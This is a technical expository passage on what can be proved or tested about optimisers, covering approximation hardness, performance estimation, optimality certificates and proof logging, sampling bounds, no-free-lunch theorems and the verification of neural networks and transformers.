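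The table also gives figures for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover. In Max-Cut, the goal is to divide a network's vertices into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In Vertex Cover, the goal is to find the smallest set of vertices that touches every link. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives the earlier limits for both. The figures for Max-Cut and MAX SAT are fractions of the best value, so higher is better. Those for Vertex Cover are performance ratios, so lower is better.

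| Problem | Best proved guarantee of an efficient algorithm | NP-hard to beat, as known before October 2026 | NP-hard to beat, as known now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | 16/17, or about 0.941 | 0.878 |
| Vertex Cover | 2 | √2, or about 1.414 | 2 |
| MAX SAT | 0.7968 | 0.875 | 0.8734 |

The Unique Games theorem limits the ratios that efficient algorithms can achieve. This differs from Rice's theorem, which limits our ability to decide which algorithms achieve them. The first limit can make such a question decidable. For Vertex Cover, if P is not NP, no program with a built-in polynomial step limit has a ratio of at most 1.9 on every network. Whether such a program stays within 1.9 is therefore decidable, because the answer is always no.

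The question is undecidable for a ratio of 2. A simple method achieves this ratio by repeatedly picking a link with neither end in the cover and adding both ends, since any cover must contain at least one of them. We can change the optimiser E from the previous section to use this method instead of the double-tree method, and to return all the vertices once M has halted. On a star, one central vertex touches every link, so returning all n vertices gives a ratio of n. The changed optimiser therefore stays within a ratio of 2 on every network if and only if M never halts.

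### Software that looks for the worst case

For some restricted families of optimisers, a computer can find the exact worst case. Performance estimation, which Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle introduced, does this for methods that follow the slope of a function downhill. One such method is gradient descent, which moves from a point x to x − ∇f(x)/L, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of f at x. If f is convex, so that it has no local minimum above the global one, its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the search starts within a distance R of the minimum, then performance estimation can find how far above the minimum the value can still be after N steps.

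Infinitely many functions meet these assumptions, but a run depends only on the values and gradients at the N + 1 points it visits and at the minimum. A list of these values and gradients belongs to some function of the required kind exactly when every pair of points satisfies a certain inequality. Standard software can then find the worst case by solving a semidefinite program over these lists. *A Complete Characterization of Optimal Subgradient Methods for Lipschitz Convex Minimization* (2026) explains that the reformulation is exact because every permitted list comes from an actual function in at most N + 2 dimensions. The software therefore returns a worst-case function along with the bound, as *U-Examples* (2026) notes.

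For gradient descent, the worst-case error is LR²/(4N + 2), and a simple function attains it. Let f(x) be x²/2 between −1 and 1, and |x| − 1/2 elsewhere, so that L = 1 and the minimum is 0, at x = 0. If the search starts at x = 21, the slope is 1 at every step, so each step reduces x by 1. After ten steps, x is 11 and f(x) is 10.5. The formula gives the same value, 21²/42 = 10.5.

Each computation covers only one value of N, so a guarantee for every N still needs an ordinary proof. In *Peppy*, Suh, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn the numerical solutions into such proofs. They gave the first proofs of exact worst-case formulas for Nesterov's 1983 fast gradient method, which other researchers had conjectured about ten years earlier from the same kind of computation.

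Rice's theorem does not apply here because the family is so narrow. For a fixed N and fixed step sizes, the question is about finitely many real numbers and polynomial inequalities between them, and Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide all such questions. This approach requires strong assumptions. The bound above does not cover the training of neural networks, whose loss functions are generally not convex. Even for convex functions, *Computer-Aided Analysis of Gradient Descent under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) reports that its version of the method does not always give the exact worst case when a weaker condition replaces the fixed limit L.

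*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, a tool that looks for problem instances on which heuristics used in computer networks perform badly. The user must be able to write the heuristic as a convex optimisation problem or as a list of constraints that its answer satisfies. MetaOpt searches for the instance with the largest gap between the heuristic's result and the optimum. This is an optimisation problem with two others nested inside it, one for the heuristic and one for the optimum. MetaOpt replaces the inner problems with conditions that hold exactly at their solutions, and passes the resulting single problem to a standard solver.

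One of the heuristics was demand pinning, which Microsoft uses to route traffic between its data centres. It sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimises only the rest. In a five-node example, a demand of 50 units takes a two-link path on which each link can carry 100, although a longer path is available. Two other demands, of 100 units each, each need a different one of those links, so only half of each is met. The network carries 150 units instead of 250. On a large real network, MetaOpt found traffic for which the loss was 33.9 per cent of total capacity, and restricting the search to realistic traffic patterns reduced this by less than one percentage point. The bad cases had small demands on long paths. The team changed the heuristic to pin only small demands with short paths, which cut the loss by a factor of 12.5.

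A gap that MetaOpt finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so it can disprove a guarantee but does not establish one. It can still lead to a theorem. Namyar and colleagues studied a heuristic for packing items with two sizes, such as memory and processor time, into as few bins as possible. They generalised the bad instances that MetaOpt found and proved that the heuristic can need at least twice as many bins as necessary at every problem size. Earlier work had shown this only in the limit of infinitely many bins.

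### Optima that no algorithm can compute

All these proofs concern problems whose optimum some algorithm can find or approximate, however slowly. Some problems have no such algorithm. *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* (Lakshmanan, 2024) shows that no algorithm can find the minimum of every continuous function, even approximately, if it can only request the function's values at chosen points, as when each value comes from a physical simulation.

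To see why, suppose the algorithm runs on a function that is zero everywhere. If it stops, it has evaluated the function at finitely many points and returned some point. A second function can be zero at all these points but dip to −1 in a narrow gap between them. On this function, the algorithm gets the same values and returns the same point, where the function is 1 above its minimum. Random choices do not help much, because the dip can be so narrow that random points almost always miss it.

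A little extra information about the function removes the obstacle. Suppose we know that the function never changes by more than 100 times the distance between two points. On the interval from 0 to 1, the optimiser can then evaluate 5,000 evenly spaced points and take the lowest value, which is within 0.01 of the minimum. In ten dimensions, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, a grid with the same spacing has about 10³⁷ points, so the optimum is computable but the search is impractical. Lakshmanan also describes an algorithm that instead needs a lower bound on the size of the region from which gradient descent leads to the global minimum.

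Having the formula for the cost is not always enough either. Let p be a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and several variables, and consider minimising 1 + r·p² over all whole-number values of the variables, where r is a positive whole number. If p is zero somewhere, the minimum is 1; if not, it is at least 1 + r. An optimiser that always came within a ratio of r would therefore have to return a zero of p whenever there is one, and evaluating p at its answer would tell us whether p has a whole-number zero. Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial, so no optimiser can guarantee any ratio for this problem.

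## What do checks of single answers and tests on samples establish?

For most optimisers, nobody has a proof that covers every instance. Users can still check each answer, or run the optimiser on a sample of instances and measure the results. Neither method requires knowing how the optimiser works. A check can prove that one answer is close to optimal, and a sample can show how good the answers are on average.

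### Certificates for one answer

Suppose an optimiser for a minimisation problem returns a solution with an objective value of 105, and someone proves that no solution has a value below 100. The performance ratio is then at most 105/100, so the solution is within 5 per cent of the optimum. This holds whether the solution came from a genetic algorithm or a lucky guess, because the proof is about the instance, not the optimiser. Such a proof is a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a terminating procedure can check.

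Discs can provide a lower bound on the length of a round trip. If we draw a disc around each city so that no two discs overlap, every trip has to enter and leave each disc. It therefore covers each radius twice, so its length is at least twice the sum of the radii. Moats, which are bands around groups of cities, can improve the bound because every trip has to cross each moat at least twice.

In the earlier example with cities at −2, 0, 1 and 5, we can put a disc of radius 2 around −2, a disc of radius 4 around 5, and a moat of width 1 between 0 and 1. Every trip then has a length of at least 2 × (2 + 4 + 1) = 14. To check this certificate, we add up the radii and moat widths between the cities in each of the six pairs and confirm that the sum is no more than their distance. Between −2 and 1, for example, the radius of 2 and the moat of 1 add up to 3, which equals the distance. The trip 0,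 1, 5, −2, 0 has length 14, so we know it is optimal without looking at the other trips. With discs alone, the bound would be only 12.

Finding the best discs and moats is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, and any solution of one gives a bound on the other. The dual here is the subtour relaxation, which George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced in 1954. It allows fractions of links and requires only that the fractions leaving any group of cities add up to at least 2. Every real trip meets this requirement, so the shortest fractional solution is never longer than the shortest trip.

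The bound can be lower than the length of the shortest trip, but on metric instances the gap is limited. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026, *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*) recall that the algorithm of Christofides and Serdyukov produces a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the subtour bound, so the shortest trip is also within that limit. Many researchers expect the true limit to be 4/3, but this is unproved even when distances count the links in a network. For that case, Gupta and colleagues found an algorithm whose trips are at most 89/64 (about 1.39) times the bound, improving on a figure of 7/5 that had stood for more than a decade.

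When the lower bound is too low, branch and bound can raise it. Suppose the best trip found so far costs 105 and the relaxation gives a lower bound of 100. The search picks a link and computes separate bounds for the trips that use it, say 103, and the trips that avoid it, say 106. Every trip either uses or avoids the link, so 103 is a lower bound for all trips, and the trip of 105 is now known to be within 2 per cent of the optimum. No trip that avoids the link can beat 105, so the search drops those trips and splits the rest again. It stops when the lower bound reaches the cost of the best trip found. If all costs are whole numbers, a bound of 104.2 is enough, because every trip must then cost at least 105.

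### Solvers that write down their proofs

A branch-and-bound run may involve millions of splits, and a mistake in one of them can make the final bound wrong, so a user who relies on that bound has to trust the whole solver. Proof logging removes the need for that trust. As *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) explains, a solver with proof logging produces both an answer and a proof that the answer is correct. The practice began with SAT solvers, which search for truth values that satisfy a logical formula, and has since spread to optimisation.

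*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes how SCIP, a solver for linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, records a run as a list of inequalities. Each inequality follows from earlier ones by a simple step. The solver may add multiples of them, round a bound, or keep an inequality that holds on both sides of a split. A much simpler program can then check the list line by line, and one such checker has a computer-checked proof of correctness.

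The list does not cover presolving, in which SCIP simplifies the problem before the search. A mistake there could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem. The same can happen when AI agents rewrite optimisation problems to make them easier to solve. An agent that accidentally drops a constraint may appear to have made the problem much easier.

In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a checker for such rewriting. It accepts a new version of a problem only with a proof that every solution of either version corresponds to a solution of the other that costs no more. The two versions then have the same optimal value, so a lower bound for one is a lower bound for the other. In a small example, up to two units of goods can be sent, and each must pass through two links in a row. Opening the links costs 1 and 2, and each unit earns 2. An agent replaces the two opening decisions with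 a single one that costs 3. This removes the solutions that open just one link, but those spend money without letting any goods through.

The checker accepted AI-made versions of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, taking a median of 0.312 seconds to read and check a certificate. It also rejected all 12,544 certificates that Bai and colleagues knew to be invalid. In one problem, the agent had cut the number of non-zero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and the check took 10.1 seconds.

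Proof logging has exposed wrong answers. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, studied a method that uses another solver to raise a lower bound, and improves a solution until its cost meets that bound. Gurobi, a commercial solver that works with rounded numbers, falsely reported optimality nine times, on four instances. A version of SCIP that avoids rounding still gave four wrong results, so exact arithmetic alone did not make the answers reliable. Writing the proofs added a median of 10.7 per cent to the solving time, but checking them took a median of 588 per cent of the solving time.

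The checker itself can be very trustworthy. *PBLean* (2026) presents one for problems with linear constraints on yes-or-no variables, and proves in Lean that any result the checker accepts is correct. Each accepted result therefore becomes a theorem in Lean.

Certificates are especially useful when nobody has read the optimiser's code. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI agent write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting rows. It may be useless or wrong on other formulas, but a verified checker examines every answer and catches the wrong ones. If the solver finds truth values, the checker substitutes them into the formula. If the solver reports that there are none, it must supply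 a proof for the checker to verify. On average, the new solvers were 12 times as fast as the best of four past competition winners on each family, or 5 times as fast including checking time.

### Why some certificates are probably long

A certificate counts as short if a computer can check it in time polynomial in the size of the instance. A trip of length 105 is a short certificate that the shortest trip is no longer than 105. Proving that this trip is optimal also requires evidence that no trip is shorter.

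An optimal solution to a linear program's dual is a short certificate of optimality. *Duality Gap, Computational Complexity and NP Completeness* (2010) relates this to the classes NP and coNP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Problems whose dual always gives the exact optimum are in both classes.

If every instance of the travelling salesman problem had a short certificate of optimality, NP and coNP would be equal. One could then certify that a logical formula has no solution by translating it into a list of cities that has a trip below a certain length exactly when the formula has a solution, and certifying that the shortest trip is at least that long. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) cites Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's result that NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has a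 polynomial-length proof of every formula that is true whatever the values of its variables.

Researchers think it "highly likely" that the two classes differ, according to *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021), but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P and NP differ. Maier reported that whether they do was still an open question in late November 2026 (*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

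The obstacle extends to near-optimal solutions. Gupta and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to approximate the shortest metric trip within a factor of 123/122. The argument about formulas therefore still works if the certificates only determine the shortest length to within a factor smaller than 123/122. Discs and moats always give a short certificate within a factor of 1.5. As the factor shrinks from 1.5 to 123/122, there is probably a point where some instances no longer have short certificates.

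*Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (2021) points out that any correct algorithm that finishes can produce a certificate, since a record of its run is evidence that the answer is right. Such a record can be exponentially long, and so can the proofs that integer-programming solvers build from rounded inequalities.

A faster algorithm would give shorter records. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. If the result holds, the new algorithm's records are shorter than exponential for very large formulas. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit.

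These results are about every instance of a problem. The certificate for the four cities on a line fits in one sentence, and many large instances also have short certificates.

### Pairing an unproved optimiser with a proved one

A certificate arrives only after the optimiser has run. A user who wants a guarantee beforehand can combine an unproved optimiser H with a method that has a proved ratio. For metric distances, a wrapper program W could do the following:

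1. Run the algorithm of Christofides and Serdyukov and keep its trip.
2. Run H separately for at most T steps.
3. If H has returned a list that contains every city exactly once, measure the length of that trip. Otherwise, discard H's output.
4. Return the shorter of the remaining trips.

W never returns a longer trip than the proved method does, so its ratio is at most 1.5 on every metric instance. H can be a neural network, a program nobody has read, or even the optimiser that fails only on instances with 1,000 or more cities. On the two clusters where that optimiser returned a trip of 1,000 kilometres, a wrapper with the double-tree method in step 1 would return a trip of at most 2.002 kilometres.

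W needs the step limit because H might run forever. It needs the check in step 3 because H could otherwise leave out a few distant cities, and W would choose the invalid trip for being shorter. W also has to measure the length itself instead of accepting a figure from H. For round trips, all this takes little time, but running the proved method as well adds to the total.

Rice's theorem does not conflict with this guarantee. Every program of the form W has a ratio of at most 1.5, so the answer to whether a given W meets this bound is always yes. Whether W is always optimal is still undecidable, because H may be the optimiser B, with T large enough for B to finish. If the machine M halts, B returns the longest trip on all instances above some size. W then falls back on the proved method, which sometimes misses the optimum.

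The design requires a fallback algorithm with a proven ratio. If distances may violate the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time method guarantees any constant ratio unless P = NP, so a fast wrapper has no such fallback. Certificates can still help there, because they do not require a guarantee in advance. They are also useful alongside a wrapper. If W returns a trip of length 105 and the subtour bound is 100, the user knows that the ratio is at most 1.05 on this instance, although the guarantee was only 1.5.

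### What a random sample shows

One can test an optimiser by drawing instances at random, running it on each with a step limit, and scoring each result from 0 to 1. The score could be 1 for a solution certified to be within 5 per cent of the optimum and 0 for anything else, including no answer. It could also be a lower bound on the optimal cost divided by the cost of the solution.

The true mean is the average score over the whole distribution from which the instances come. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the average of n independent scores is likely to be from it:

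P(the sample average is off by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For t = 0.05, the right-hand side falls below 5 per cent once n is at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738. If an optimiser averages 0.90 on 738 instances, its true mean is between 0.85 and 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that the method gives an interval containing the true mean at least 95 times in 100. A margin of 0.01 requires 18,445 instances.

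The formula does not depend on the optimiser or on the size of the instances. Any program run with a step limit gives each instance a definite score, or a random score if the program makes random choices, and the inequality holds for all random quantities between 0 and 1. It applies equally to the genetic algorithm that simulates Turing machines and to the nearest neighbour rule.

Loscos and colleagues concluded that statistics cannot predict stochastic local search in general. Their conclusion holds for claims that cover every instance and for runs without a time limit, so it does not contradict the point above. The optimiser A answers only if M halts, so without a step limit a tester never knows whether to wait longer, and no sample is enough to determine A's true mean.

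The randomness that Hoeffding's inequality needs comes from the tester's choice of instances, so the inequality applies whether or not the optimiser is random or its answer to a particular instance is predictable. With a step limit and a fixed distribution of instances, a tester can therefore estimate the average for any optimiser, including those for which Rice's theorem rules out a general test of optimality.

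An average is easier to learn than a statement about all instances because rare failures hardly affect it. Any distribution over lists of cities assigns nearly all its probability to lists below some size. An optimiser that fails only above that size has a nearly perfect mean, and the test measures this correctly. If all 738 runs succeed, the failure rate is below 0.41 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing by the same method that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million successes in a row.

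The scores must also have a fixed range. Suppose an optimiser has a performance ratio of 1 on all but one instance in a million, and a ratio of a billion on that one. Its mean ratio is about 1,001, but 738 tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the bad instance and giving an average of exactly 1. Dividing the optimal cost by the cost of the solution avoids this problem because the result is never above 1, but the average is then a poor guide to how bad the worst failures are.

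The last condition is that the instances in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. The results of testing a route planner on last year's orders apply to next year only if the orders stay similar.

### Choosing and tuning

People often run many optimisers on the same sample and keep the best, but the best one's score then tends to overstate how well it performs in general. Suppose each of 1,000 optimisers solves each instance with probability one half, independently of the others. On a sample of 20 instances, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one optimiser solves 17 or more, even though each has a true success rate of only 50 per cent.

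A larger sample corrects for this. The chance that at least one of k averages is off by 0.05 or more is at most k times the chance for a single one. Testing on ln(2k/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) instances therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that all k averages are within 0.05 of their true means. The winner's true mean is then at most 0.1 below that of the best candidate.

| What the sample has to cover | Instances needed |
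|---|---|
| One program, chosen before the test | 738 |
| 1,000 programs | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 programs | 3,501 |
| Every setting of two 32-bit parameters | 9,611 |
| Every program text of 10,000 bytes | About 11.1 million |

The number of instances grows only with the logarithm of k, so comparing a million programs takes less than five times as many as testing one. The fourth row covers automatic tuning of two numbers, such as a mutation rate and a population size, by any search method. The last row covers any short program an AI agent might write after studying the sample, but it requires too many instances to be practical for most problems.

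Tuning on one set of instances and testing the finished program on new ones requires fewer instances. The program is fixed before the test, so 738 new instances are enough. Green and colleagues did this with their AI-written SAT solvers. The agent received 80 per cent of the formulas in each family and saw its scores only on those. The evaluation used the remaining 20 per cent.

A solver's score on a formula was the time it took, or twice the time limit if it failed. Dividing by twice the time limit puts the score between 0 and 1. A test on 738 new formulas would estimate the average time to within a tenth of the time limit. A family of 100 formulas leaves only 20 for the test, and the margin is then about 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.6 of the time limit. This makes the predicted speed uncertain, but the answers are still safe to use because the checker examines each one.

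### How often do random programs fail late?

A check that is always correct for a program with a step limit can take as much computation as running the program in full. Pérez-Acle measured how often a much shorter test gives the wrong answer on programs not designed to defeat it. The experiment used 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 for each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Each program could count up and down, jump, publish a number, stop or perform a forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the forbidden operation.

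Only 1.6 per cent of the programs ever performed the operation. Pérez-Acle excluded from the error counts the few programs whose eventual behaviour no method in the experiment could determine. The table gives the share of unsafe programs that passed at the length where that share was highest.

| Length of the test | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2 per cent |
| 16 steps | 2.9 per cent |
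| 32 steps | 0.2 per cent |
| 64 steps | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | None |

At each length, half of the unsafe programs performed the operation within the first few steps. A long delay requires a loop that counts to a large number and then does something new, and random instructions seldom produce one. Misses became more frequent as programs grew. The 8-step test missed none of the four-instruction programs but 30.2 per cent of those with 24 instructions.

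Pérez-Acle also tested whether a program publishes the same sequence of numbers for two different secret inputs. Between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the programs that meet this requirement failed the test, however long it ran. These programs publish the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so at any moment one record is longer than the other.

These rates apply only to programs drawn in this way. A programmer can write a delay of any length in a few lines. One of Pérez-Acle's programs looks for a square of at least a million before it performs the forbidden operation, and a test has to run for 1,001 steps to catch it. Another first searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and it passed every test of up to a million steps.

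Training and debugging change the rates too, because they remove the failures that tests reveal. Suppose a developer discards every program that fails the 8-step test. At a length of 24 instructions, about half a per cent of the original programs are unsafe but pass. The developer has fewer unsafe programs than before, but the same test can't detect those that remain, because they all perform the operation after the eighth step. Designing or training a program until it passes its tests is the same kind of selection.

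### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes confuse Rice's theorem with a result about averages that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) states that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way to assign scores to a fixed, finite set of candidate solutions. This holds for any performance measure based on the scores they obtain. The methods must be black-box, meaning that they get information about the problem only by evaluating candidates, and they must not evaluate the same candidate twice.

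Suppose three candidates have costs 1, 2 and 3, with all six orders equally likely. Whichever candidate a search evaluates first, its cost is 1 with probability 1/3. If its cost is 2 or 3, the other two candidates are equally likely to be the best, so the result doesn't help choose which to evaluate next. Every search therefore needs two evaluations on average to find the best candidate. In general, if all cost functions are equally likely, the costs already seen give no information about the others, and no method can beat random search on average.

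Six cost functions are enough for the example because shuffling any function's costs among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set. When all the cost functions in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally on average if and only if the set has this property. When the probabilities are unequal, the condition is that any two functions that differ only by such a shuffle must be equally likely (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*).

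Real problems rarely meet this condition. Five cities have 12 possible round trips, but the lengths of all 12 follow from 10 distances. If we shuffle the lengths among the trips, usually no set of distances fits the result. Trips that share most of their links tend to have similar lengths, and local search uses this. McDermott cites proofs that the travelling salesman problem does not meet the condition, so the theorem does not prevent one method from being better than another on it. The nearest neighbour rule is also not a black-box method, because it reads the distances.

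McDermott argues that general-purpose methods may already be specialised enough to do well, because the problems people want to solve have structure that almost all possible cost functions lack. This is a reply to the common paraphrase that an algorithm has to be specialised to a problem domain to do well. Everitt and colleagues examined a very broad assumption about structure, under which a cost function is more likely if a shorter program can generate it. Some methods then do better than others on average, but the advantage is small. Under weak conditions, no computable method does much better than random search.

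A test on a sample can show whether the condition fails. If a black-box search that never repeats a candidate beats random search by more than sampling error could explain, the theorem does not apply to the distribution the instances come from.

Rice's theorem applies even to optimisers for a single problem, such as the travelling salesman problem, and involves no average over cost functions. It limits what an algorithm can determine about optimisers from their programs. The no-free-lunch theorems instead limit how well optimisers can perform, even if we know everything about how they work. Where these theorems apply, they also make performance easy to predict. For example, with three candidates and all orders equally likely, every search that never repeats a candidate needs exactly two evaluations on average.

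## What can be decided about neural networks and learned optimisers?

A trained neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and even the people who built the network usually cannot tell from them what it will do. For many networks, Rice's theorem does not rule out an algorithm that could tell, because these networks are far from Turing-complete. What an algorithm can decide about a network depends on whether the network's inputs can be arbitrarily long and how precisely it calculates.

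In each row of this table, the program is a network with fixed weights.

| System | One input | Inputs a typical property covers | Deciding the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network of ReLU units | A fixed number of values | Infinitely many points in a bounded region | NP-complete |
| Transformer with hard attention and fixed precision | A text | Infinitely many texts, of every length | EXPSPACE-complete |
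| Transformer with softmax attention and unlimited precision | A text | Infinitely many texts, of every length | Undecidable |
| Transformer that generates text without a limit | A prompt | A single prompt is enough | Undecidable |

### Networks with a fixed number of inputs

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a network that computes the larger of two numbers x and y. Its three units compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. For x = 3 and y = 5, the units give 0, 5 and 0, so the output is 5.

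Suppose we want to prove that the output is never below x when both numbers lie between −10 and 10. We cannot test every pair, because there are infinitely many, but we can check the cases in which each unit is on or off. A unit that is on passes its total along, and a unit that is off gives zero. The units for y and −y together always contribute y, so only the unit for x − y matters. If it is on, the output is (x − y) + y, which is x. If it is off, the output is y, which is then at least x, so the claim holds for every pair.

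The same reasoning shows that an algorithm can decide, for any network of ReLU units, whether the outputs satisfy given linear inequalities for every input in a region. A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ combinations of on and off units. Within each combination the output is a linear function of the input, so a linear program can check whether the property fails there. Such properties are semantic and non-trivial, but Rice's theorem does not apply because these networks cannot carry out every computation.

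Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* that the problem is NP-complete. If the property fails, the on-off combination at a failing input is a short certificate. The problem is NP-hard because we can turn a logical formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could still be fractions, so a second output sums ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly if some input brings the first output to 1 and the second to 0.

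### The 2026 verification competition

Even a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of "on" and "off" units, too many to try one by one. The best tools instead calculate upper and lower limits on each unit's total over the whole region. Many units turn out to be always on or always off. If the resulting limits on the output are too loose to settle the question, the tool picks an undecided unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, much as branch and bound does with a link in a round trip.

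In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on 3,373 questions in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

One group of 186 questions concerns 45 networks that generate turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs. When researchers first studied these questions, some took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question. Another group consisted of 100 random logical formulas, with up to 100 variables, written as networks much as described above. Four tools settled all of them, so the examples people try of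 an NP-hard problem are not necessarily hard.

Tools still cannot settle some other questions in the time allowed. Kaulen had trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and checked each on 10,000 images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 per cent of the checks ran out of time. The competition included 60 of these questions, chosen to favour slow ones, and the winner settled 38. The 94 per cent success rate partly depends on choices like this one. Some contributors removed easy questions and others set short time limits, so the rate does not estimate how often a tool would succeed on a new network.

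A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but must trust the tool when it reports that there is none. The organisers do not yet ask for proofs that others could check, although they name this as a long-term goal. They counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Many tools also analyse networks in exact arithmetic, whereas networks run on rounded numbers, so a property that holds only narrowly in the analysis may fail when the network runs.

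### Small transformers and very large counters

Language models are transformers, which can read texts of any length. A transformer turns each symbol into a list of numbers and updates the lists layer by layer. In an attention layer, each position receives numbers from other positions according to a score. Under unique hard attention, it receives them only from the highest-scoring position, and ties always go to the leftmost or always to the rightmost. Language models use softmax attention, a weighted average over all positions, but theorists often study hard attention because it is simpler.

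Suppose the numbers at the last position determine whether a transformer accepts or rejects a text. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the transformer accepts any text. If "accept" stands for a forbidden output, this means deciding whether that output can ever occur. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention, even with fixed precision, meaning a constant number of bits per value. It is therefore decidable, but as hard as any problem solvable with memory exponential in the input size. The same holds for the equivalence problem, which is to decide whether two transformers accept the same texts.

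The proof shows that a small transformer can force an accepted text to be extremely long. Take texts made of blocks, each with a four-bit number, a letter and the sign #:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

At each #, attention fetches the four bits before the previous #, and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. It also checks that the text starts at 0000 and ends at 1111. An accepted text therefore has 16 blocks, or 96 symbols. With 20 bits instead of four, the transformer grows only slightly, but an accepted text has 1,048,576 blocks and about 23 million symbols.

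The counter can be made to restart at zero whenever it reaches the end. Each full count then forms a row, and the letters in a row can describe the tape of a Turing machine, with one block per cell. Attention can fetch the most recent block with the same number, which describes the same cell one row earlier, so the transformer can check that each row follows from the previous row by the machine's rules. As in the tile puzzle, an accepted text is a complete record of a computation, but here the tape has exponentially many cells. Deciding whether such a text exists means deciding whether a machine with that much memory accepts.

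Bergsträßer and colleagues apply this to a machine that counts in binary on a tape of 2ⁿ cells. The transformer's size is polynomial in n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ rows. Anyone who tested this transformer would see it reject every text they could write, even though it accepts at least one longer text.

The construction depends on fetching the most recent matching block. If every layer can use only earlier positions and ties always go to the leftmost one, the problem is in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other types of transformer that cannot hold large counters and so might be easier to verify. They set the weights in their construction by hand, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact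 transformers.

### Averages that multiply

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that emptiness (whether a model accepts any input at all) is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention and no limit on precision, even with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the symbols.

The proof uses averages to multiply. Softmax attention gives a plain average when all scores are equal. If the text is aabbb followed by an end marker, it has six positions, and one layer can compute the share of positions that hold an a, 2/6 or 1/3, and pass this number to every position. ReLU units then keep the number where the symbol is b and replace it with zero elsewhere. Three of the six positions now hold 1/3, so the next average is 1/6. This equals (2 × 3)/6², the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by the square of the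 length.

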